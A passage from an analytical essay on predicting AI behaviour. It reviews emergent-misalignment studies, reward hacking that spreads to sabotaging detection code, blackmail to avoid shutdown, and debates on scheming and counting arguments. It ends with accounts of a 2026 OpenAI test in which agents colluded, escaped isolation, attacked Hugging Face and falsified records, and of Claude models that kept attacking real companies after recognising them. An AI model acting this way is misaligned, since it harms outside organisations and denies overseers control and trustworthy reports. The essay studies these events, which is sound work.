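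Distance stops working, even on the question it addresses, when prompts differ only in wording. Li and colleagues added a few random fragments of text to the end of each of eight questions. The meaning stayed the same, but the evilness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question, and distance was almost useless for predicting these differences. A more detailed formula did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but the researchers had to fit it to the answers of a model that was already misaligned.

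Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They tried several training schedules to see whether any would lead a model to a less harmful solution that fitted the examples equally well, but found none that worked well. We'd expect this if Soligo and colleagues are right that the general solution is easier to reach.

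Li and colleagues found that the internal pattern of misalignment in a model trained on insecure code had little in common with the pattern in models trained on bad advice. This goes against the explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who had reported that models fine-tuned on different flawed datasets all develop nearly the same pattern, and that removing it makes them behave better. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. A developer who relied on the earlier finding and tried to repair the model this way would have made it worse.

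### How reliable the measurements are

All these forecasts depend on measuring misalignment, and the usual method is crude. Another language model scores each answer, and answers below a cut-off count as misaligned. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many studies also use only about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten.

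Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd examples, such as an assistant that likes out-of-tune recorder solos, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Training on crude jokes about bodily functions produced a rate of 4.5%. So a rate of about 5% might mean only that the training data were unusual. One reader of the post by Turner and colleagues pointed out that the original GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the main test questions but only 5.7% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance. This casts some doubt on the early results, but unusual data alone can't explain rates of 40%.

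Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned one model alternately on risky and on sound financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice were enough to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They reproduced the basic effect, but they think earlier studies overstate how robust it is.

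This fragility makes behaviour harder to predict. If the effect depends on the length of the answers, or on whether the same content appears as advice or as code (which made a difference of about half in Li and colleagues' experiments), a forecaster has to pay attention to details that look irrelevant.

Domingues and colleagues have built a better test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They also made a harmless version of almost every flawed dataset, with the same prompts but good answers. Across eight models, training on the harmless versions caused almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. However, models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. A developer who correctly forecast that a model would give misaligned answers 20% of the time still wouldn't know whether to expect flattery or help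 with weapons.

### A model that learned to cheat

In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on written examples of the answers they wanted. Companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. During this training, a model can learn behaviour that nobody put in the data, including reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded.

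In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from the company's own training process that they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to make a program quit before any of the tests could fail, so the grader counted it as a success. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended.

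Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it for code to help detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it worked more independently, so a company that tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

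The researchers prevented most of this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although the model still cheated. Similarly, training on insecure code did no damage when the request said the code was for a security class. In both cases the model seems to have generalised from what the behaviour implied about the assistant as well as from the behaviour itself. In their slides, Soligo and colleagues call instructions of this kind "a surprisingly good mitigation", so the remedy was apparently no easier to predict than the misbehaviour.

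The researchers had made cheating more likely by describing the tricks and choosing tasks with known flaws, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training has this result. But the tasks were real, and the harm was less obvious than in the earlier experiments. Soligo and colleagues worry more about unexpected generalisation that nobody knows about yet than about emergent misalignment, which they don't find very worrying in itself because a model that praises Hitler is easy to catch. A model that behaves well in chats but sabotages code is closer to what they worry about.

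The cheating experiment was also a different kind of surprise from the insecure code experiment. By late 2025 researchers knew that narrow bad behaviour could spread, so they had a reason to look for it in a new kind of training. They knew which tests to run, though they couldn't have predicted how far the behaviour would spread.

### Which kinds of training have become easier to predict

Prediction has improved most for fine-tuning on small sets of written examples. In early 2025, Evans knew of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment. In 2026, a forecaster could rank the risks of an unfamiliar dataset much better than chance, without training the model first. A developer with several candidate datasets could already use the forecaster to decide which ones to examine more carefully, but not to declare any of them safe.

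There is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on written examples, and both say that other kinds of training remain to be studied. Chen and colleagues mention a related method, from Bergen and colleagues, that examines a model's internal workings to predict what it will learn from data about people's preferences. That task is quite different from predicting what a model will discover for itself over a long series of programming tasks, where researchers can't find the behaviour by reading the data. No one has tested the four-signal forecaster on pre-training or on datasets as large as those companies use for their main models.

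Every question in the benchmark also names the failure to look for, but the most worrying surprises are failures that nobody has thought to ask about. A dataset that causes one failure on the list usually causes several, and the signal *B* has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures. A forecaster might therefore be able to warn that a dataset is likely to do damage without knowing what kind. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by hiding some of the failures while building the forecaster and then checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them, but they haven't yet done so.

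## Whether failed predictions make danger more likely

Step 2 of the argument is the inference from poor prediction to danger. Developers do predict badly, at least for new abilities and misbehaviour, but that alone doesn't show that the behaviour they failed to predict will be harmful. The economist Tyler Cowen starts from the same inability to predict and concludes that people should worry less.

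### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023. The Free Press, a news site, reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). The essay is about existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad.

Nobody who saw the first printing presses had much idea what they would change. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but Cowen also counts the writings of Lenin and Hitler and the religious wars of the seventeenth century among its effects. He still thinks the press was worth having. People did no better at predicting the effects of fossil fuels or fire. Cowen argues that if nobody could foresee the long-run effects of those technologies, nobody can foresee those of AI, including the people who predict extinction.

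Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He thinks clever people talk themselves into expecting a catastrophe because destroying is easier than creating. A story of collapse is therefore shorter and clearer than one in which society adapts, which has many parts that are hard to imagine together. The longer people spend imagining futures from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, and they mistake the ease of telling the story for evidence that it will happen. He calls this an "illusion of predictability".

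Cowen considers the objection that people wouldn't board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land, and answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He thinks the slow, safe period that most living Americans grew up in is ending anyway, so people have to choose between an uncertain future with AI and an uncertain future without it. In his view, the future with AI at least offers large benefits, including help against other existential risks.

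### The starship and the three defences

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, which named the safe uncertainty fallacy, Scott Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No one could predict what would happen next, but hardly anyone would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind and considers three candidates.

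Whether the rarity of things that kill everyone makes extinction unlikely depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which we take the probability. Roughly a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none wiped out humanity, so the rate for inventions is about 0%. But about a dozen times in human ancestry a more intelligent species has followed an older one, and according to Alexander the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, so the rate for smarter successors is about 100%. People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Anyone who relies on the rate for inventions has to explain why AI is more like the printing press than a new species, which is as hard as making any other argument about AI.

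A long list of possible futures doesn't show that any one of them is unlikely, because a list has as many items as its writer includes and nothing makes them equally likely. In Alexander's example, aliens might kill everyone, but they might also want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If killing everyone is one item in a list of a hundred, its chance seems to be 1%, and with more imagination Alexander could get it below 0.5%. Any future is improbable if described in enough detail. The chance of exactly 7.3 millimetres of rain tomorrow is tiny even when the chance of rain is 60%, and people deciding whether to take an umbrella need to know the chance of rain.

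The last possibility is that a claim counts as false until someone proves it. Alexander compares this reasoning to that of doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied the question. Without proof either way, people still have to make a best guess. His own guess was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%.

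These replies work, but Alexander goes too far when he adds that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't be true together, yet giving each of them 50% adds up to 150%. The rule's result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, which was also the problem with counting the aliens' motives.

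### What is left of Cowen's position

Alexander's quotations leave out the passage about the plane and Cowen's support for research on preventing misalignment, some of which Cowen has funded. Cowen wasn't simply inferring safety from ignorance. If slowing down also has unpredictable results, then ignorance seems to count against both options, so somebody has to compare them.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, agrees with Cowen that doing nothing is just one more option, but argues that comparing options requires probabilities, even bad ones. Nobody had large statistical trials to draw on before the *Challenger* launch. Risk managers regularly rely on imprecise, contested probabilities from experts' judgement because they have nothing better when a choice is unavoidable. Cowen himself writes that the good from AI will considerably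 outweigh the bad, even though he says nobody can make long-range forecasts of this sort.

Cowen's historical examples also concern a different kind of prediction. The effects of printing depended on what millions of people did with it over centuries, whereas step 1 of the argument for caution is about how a particular model will behave in the coming months. Cowen accepts that people can forecast the short term, if imperfectly, so being unable to predict the year 2100 doesn't excuse failing to check whether a model sabotages code.

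His warning about storytelling is the part I would expect a pessimist to find hardest to dismiss.

*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen's post about an interview, summarises his demand that people worried about AI make a more convincing case before they give the state more power to reduce a risk that is "far from certain". The demand is fair when applied to anyone who treats a vivid scenario as evidence. People who say that disaster is likely need to make that case, but those who say only that the risk is too large to ignore have less to prove.

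### What doubt does to an estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what a person should do with a risk estimate when the argument behind it may be wrong. They were writing about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Their formula applies to any argument about a catastrophe:

*P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)*

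*X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the statement that the argument is sound. *P(X|A)* is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, the only number an expert's calculation supplies. *P(X|not A)* is the chance of catastrophe if the argument has a serious flaw. The overall chance is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound or flawed.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the argument fails. A developer presents a reassuring argument that puts the risk at one in a million, and we are 99% sure that the argument is sound:

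*0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005*

The risk is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a flaw. Now take an alarming argument that puts the risk at 95%, and suppose we give it an even chance of being sound:

*0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5*

Here doubt has cut the risk from 95% to 50%. With other levels of confidence, the same two arguments give:

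| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk after a reassuring argument (one in a million) | Risk after an alarming argument (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 14% |

Doubt raises low estimates and lowers high ones, and as doubt grows, both approach 5%. Someone who distrusts all theories about AI therefore has equally good reason to reject an estimate of one in a million and an estimate of 95%. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry, but they concentrate on cases where doubt raises the estimate because their subject is arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

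The weak point is the 5%, which matters most for judging reassurance but does not come from any argument. Replacing it with 0.1% lowers the estimate from the reassuring argument from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 90,000, while the estimate from the alarming argument only falls from 50% to 48%. Ord and colleagues call this number the hardest part to estimate.

The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate. In one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. One analysis of whether a collider could turn the Earth into an exotic kind of matter needed around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance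 of containing an error, which is far higher than its estimate of the risk, less than 2 in a billion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he had overlooked something was far greater than that, so no one should be as confident as his figure implies, though he may well have been right that the risk was negligible.

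A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The American collider covered by the 30-step analysis had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. After correcting the gap, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

Some critics think this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no one knows of a mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel. That reply works less well for AI because there are plausible mechanisms for harm, and researchers have already seen models sabotage code. Cowen could still say that a world without advanced AI has dangers too, and that these cancel some of the risk. How much they cancel depends on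 the size of the dangers, which the formula doesn't help to estimate.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a nuclear device in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a risk assessment can fail: the general theory may be inadequate, the model of the particular case may leave something out, or someone may miscalculate. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of the lithium-7 in the device, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They were capable physicists who knew the stakes, and they had much better theory than anyone has for trained neural networks.

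This is a single case, and Ord and colleagues picked it because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such errors happen. But it does show why errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, since a yield of 3 megatons would have disappointed the designers but killed no one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designers clear an area large enough for a 10-megaton explosion and predict 6 megatons. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 megaton, the chance of going over 10 is about 3 in 100,000. If the standard deviation is 4 megatons, the chance is 16%, even though the prediction is the same and still equally likely to be too high or too low. If they had predicted 14 megatons, the same increase in standard deviation would have reduced the chance of going over 10 from near certainty to 84%.

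Worse prediction therefore makes harm more likely when people's best guess is that they are on the safe side of some limit. This version of step 2 doesn't depend on surprises being bad on average. It also fits most releases of AI models, because a developer who expected a model to do serious damage normally wouldn't release it. But it applies only where a surprise could plausibly cross such a limit, which isn't the case for a poetry generator.

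### Amodei's moderate argument

Amodei first cites unpredictability to argue against the confident pessimists, who say that training will inevitably teach models to seek power. He thinks they treat a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions as proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about these systems turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how behaviour generalises across millions of training tasks.

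He then offers what he considers a more moderate and more robust case for concern, which doesn't require knowing which particular scenario will come true. He argues that models develop many kinds of strange, unwanted behaviour for many different reasons. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as developers build models that can carry out longer tasks. Some will also be destructive, first on a small scale and perhaps eventually on a very large one.

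His examples are deliberately varied. A model might absorb so much science fiction about rebellious machines that it comes to expect itself to rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might develop a personality that we'd call paranoid or violent in a person. It might even seek power because it picked up that trait from fiction, not because it reasoned that power is useful. Models behave differently in different circumstances, so testing could miss any of these problems.

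Amodei doesn't rely on any one of these scenarios, though Cowen could rightly call each a distant possibility. Dismissing the overall danger because each scenario is unlikely would repeat the mistake about rainfall. If there were twenty such scenarios, no two of which could both happen, and each had a 0.5% chance, the chance that one of them would happen would be 10%.

Using unpredictability to dismiss one forecast and support another seems inconsistent, since "some fraction will be destructive" is also a forecast. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* removes most of the inconsistency, because it implies that someone who distrusts theory should move down from an estimate of 95% and up from one in a million. Amodei does both. His forecast is also weaker than the pessimists' and is supported by observations, since models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests.

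Amodei doesn't say what fraction of unforeseen behaviours would be both persistent and destructive. Suppose 1 in 100 is persistent, and 1 in 100 of those is seriously destructive. If a model has ten independent unforeseen behaviours, the chance that at least one is both is 0.1%. If it has a thousand, the chance is nearly 10%. His argument is consistent with either number, but the two would justify quite different amounts of caution. He accepts something like this in his policy advice, where he favours limited rules for now and stronger ones if stronger evidence turns up.

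### Do most surprises lead somewhere bad?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict what an AI will want, but they also think the share of bad outcomes is close to 100%. These claims are compatible because, on their view, very few of the possible outcomes are good. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to their book, mentions their comparison to a lottery, where people can predict that a given ticket will lose without knowing the winning number.

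Their book's website gives the reasoning in its answer to why an AI would end up with goals it wasn't trained to have. An AI trained to paint a barn red may end up preferring smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which would get the barn painted. Once the AI was much more intelligent, it would pursue whichever preferences it happened to have, and few of the possibilities would be good for us.

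MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the research institute where both men work, compares this with the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nourishing food until they could manufacture junk food. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the argument relies on the analogy with evolution where it should rely on evidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that the analogy can also support optimism, since most people still want children even though contraception lets them avoid having any.

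Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the counting itself. They address a related argument that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers than honest models.

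They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. A network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits could be asked 100 million different questions, each with 19,999 possible answers. A training set of 992 examples fixes only 992 of those answers, so the number of rules that fit the examples perfectly has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these rules give nonsense on new questions. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but real networks trained on this task learn to add.

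Networks can learn the bad rules. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. The weights of these networks were quite similar to those of good ones. Ordinary training still avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples in a task where guessing would get 50%, so it evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training examples.

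This is a serious problem for the simple version of the counting argument. Belrose and Pope then say that there is very little reason left to expect scheming, and put the chance of it arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is a much stronger claim, because refuting an argument for danger doesn't show that danger is improbable, just as finding a gap in a collider's safety case doesn't show that the collider is dangerous.

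Their critics answer in the comments that nobody should count all the possibilities equally. Networks tend to learn simple rules, partly because more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one. "Add the numbers" is much simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. It doesn't follow that "be helpful to people" is simpler than all the other goals that would produce good behaviour in training. On this view, the argument about goals still holds even though the one about arithmetic fails. Another commenter wonders what the counting adds if everything depends on how the possibilities are weighted.

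An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some support to each side. They trained a system to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right and ignored the coin, so it scored perfectly with the wrong goal. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games was enough to correct this. The system learned the intended rule even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new examples. But a developer has to know to vary the coin's position.

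*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains why more careful counting can't settle the matter. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, how likely is a random straight line across the circle, from edge to edge, to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The answers differ because each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities. "A random AI goal" is ambiguous in the same way until someone describes the process that produces the goal.

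In the discussion below the post, its author gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce an animal with legs. Counting alone would lead us to expect intelligent animals to be legless, but evolution favours legs strongly enough to make the count irrelevant. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favours not harming people as strongly. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it provides less the more the count differs from how developers really train models. One defender of counting largely agrees. He would start with astronomically poor odds for a random network, improve them enormously to account for training on human text, and spend most of his effort working out how large that improvement should be.

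Whether unexpected behaviour tends to be harmful depends on what training favours. A little direct evidence for this comes from fine-tuning experiments by Soligo and colleagues and by Domingues and colleagues, in which training on bad advice made models generally harmful and training on good answers didn't. This is encouraging for developers whose data and scoring are sound, but worrying for those who have rewarded something bad without noticing.

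Cowen used the remark that destroying is easier than creating to explain why people are too gloomy, but it is true of the world as well as of stories. An unplanned change to a working power grid or a company's accounts is much more likely to do harm than good. The more access a model has to such systems, the more likely its unexpected actions are to be harmful, even if its goals are no worse.

None of this yields a precise number, but the formula can combine both camps' views. A reader might give Belrose and Pope's optimism a 60% chance of being sound and MIRI's pessimism 10%, and put the risk at 5% if both are wrong. The calculation uses 0.1% as the optimists' figure for catastrophe, although theirs covers only scheming. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or nearly 11%. Most of that comes from MIRI's argument, which the reader finds least convincing. If the reader's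 confidence in it fell from 10% to 1%, and the difference went to the optimists, the total would drop to about 2.5%.

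## The record of past surprises, good and bad

People have trained neural networks for decades and have often been surprised by the results. This record is one way to judge whether surprises tend to be harmful without counting hypothetical goals. Optimists think it supports their view because, as they read it, trained systems have mostly surprised people by working better than theory predicted and by following human intentions more closely than theorists of AI risk expected.

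### The optimists' evidence

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who disputed the counting argument for scheming, also wrote the essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a more pessimistic researcher, quotes their view that a 1% chance of human extinction from AI is "a tail risk worth considering". In a separate essay, Pope argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many new fields and departs from human values. That essay won a $50,000 prize in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

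Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives more recent evidence in *Alignment is not solved*, which he posted in January 2026. He had expected bad news because companies were using much more reinforcement learning and the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler", and most of these models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Leike was nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues, which he now says "didn't age well".

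Anthropic measures alignment with an automated auditor, a model that puts another model into a scenario (such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web) and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the result. On this measure, the model Anthropic released in September 2025 was much better than its models from May, and its November model was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with the best of them. Some extra training data and tasks reduced the kind of misbehaviour that includes blackmail to "essentially 0". Leike's main conclusion is that developers can greatly improve a model's behaviour with fairly simple steps.

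A model might score well on alignment tests because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. If the model had been hiding bad behaviour from its testers, removing the data should have made it look worse, but it became both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Other changes to its training could have contributed, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

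Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees the same trend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". So some people who don't share the optimists' conclusions agree with their account of 2025. But all of these judgements predate July 2026.

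### Twelve surprises

The table below lists some of the best-known good and bad surprises. Companies have since replaced all the models involved in the surprises from before 2025.

| Surprise | What people expected | What happened | Who came to harm | Caught before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, 2013 (history) | Changes too small to see wouldn't affect an image classifier | Such changes made it misidentify the image | Nobody in the experiments | Found in research, never fully fixed |
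| Very large networks, 2010s (history) | Networks with more weights than examples would just memorise | They did well on new examples | Nobody | Yes, in research |
| Boat-racing game, 2016 (history) | The program would finish the race | It kept collecting the same targets instead | Nobody | Yes, in research |
| GPT-3, 2020 (history) | A new task would need fine-tuning | It picked up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt | Nobody | Yes |
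| Following instructions, 2022 (history) | Training mostly in English would mainly help in English | Models followed instructions in other languages too | Nobody | Yes |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 (history) | A helpful search assistant | It threatened users and urged a journalist to leave his wife | Some users | No |
| Insecure code, early 2025 | Narrow training would have a narrow effect | The model misbehaved in general | Nobody | Yes, in research |
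| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A more pleasant assistant | It flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | Users, to an unknown extent | No; OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Models would accept being replaced | Many threatened a fictional employee | Nobody | Found in tests, though some models were already on sale |
| Safety training, late 2025 | More reinforcement learning would bring more misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in tests fell sharply | Nobody | Yes |
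| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Models would attack only simulated companies | They broke into real ones | At least three organisations | No |
| OpenAI's security tests, July 2026 | Agents would work alone | About 700 attacked Hugging Face together | Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself | OpenAI never meant to release the main model |

"Caught before release" was a reasonable test of safety while a model could only hurt people who used it. In the last two rows, the damage happened during testing, so keeping the model off the market didn't protect anyone from it.

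Some of the good surprises also made bad ones possible. For example, a model unexpectedly learned to follow instructions in a rare language, which made it possible for users to get around its refusals by switching to that language.

The GPT-4o update passed tests that companies normally trust. OpenAI's standard measures looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update without a test for flattery.

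Anthropic has since blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This explanation fits one of Amodei's scenarios, in which a model absorbs too much science fiction. But Anthropic has also described newer failures of other kinds, in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled transcripts or coached a person who was standing in for someone else.

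### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It used agents, which are models that work through a task on a computer by themselves. About 700 of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say any important removal is noted in the text.

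The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure everything they could do. It intended them to work alone and without the internet. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and asked for help. Others answered. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

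Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and none of this improved the agents' scores.

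The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in anyway. They thought it might help with the cheating and tended to want to help their "peers".

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she had got wrong. She had expected a few agents to escape separately, perhaps with an occasional note between them, and to be looking for the answers. She hadn't foreseen that agents would risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, sometimes under pressure from other agents. She also hadn't expected them to work so hard at falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had run a different command from the one on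 record. The trials were small and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, though people read the same records.

Cotra has thought about dangerous AI for years, so she is a good example of an informed person. Other parts of the attack were less surprising. Reward hacking is at least as old as the boat example in the table, which OpenAI cites. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, says the intrusion matched a scenario that the industry had been forecasting. People had foreseen attacks by AI agents in general, but not that one would start from a safety test, or that agents meant to have no contact with each other would organise it.

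OpenAI also had warnings. An agent left the first such note on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. By 4 July the agents had overloaded a shared service until it stopped working. The staff who repaired it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signs.

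When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI believes the communication generalised from other training that taught agents to work in teams. Nobody at the company had predicted that, though anyone who measured it could have seen it in the data.

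Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models on its site. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* says agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to them, 11 days after the message board appeared and three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

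While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with leading commercial models and was surprised when their safeguards blocked the work. The safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face used a downloadable model instead.

### Break-ins by Claude

Two days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

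Each test told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to break into a fictional company. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, the internet was in fact available. The three models involved behaved differently when they met real systems:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of company data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
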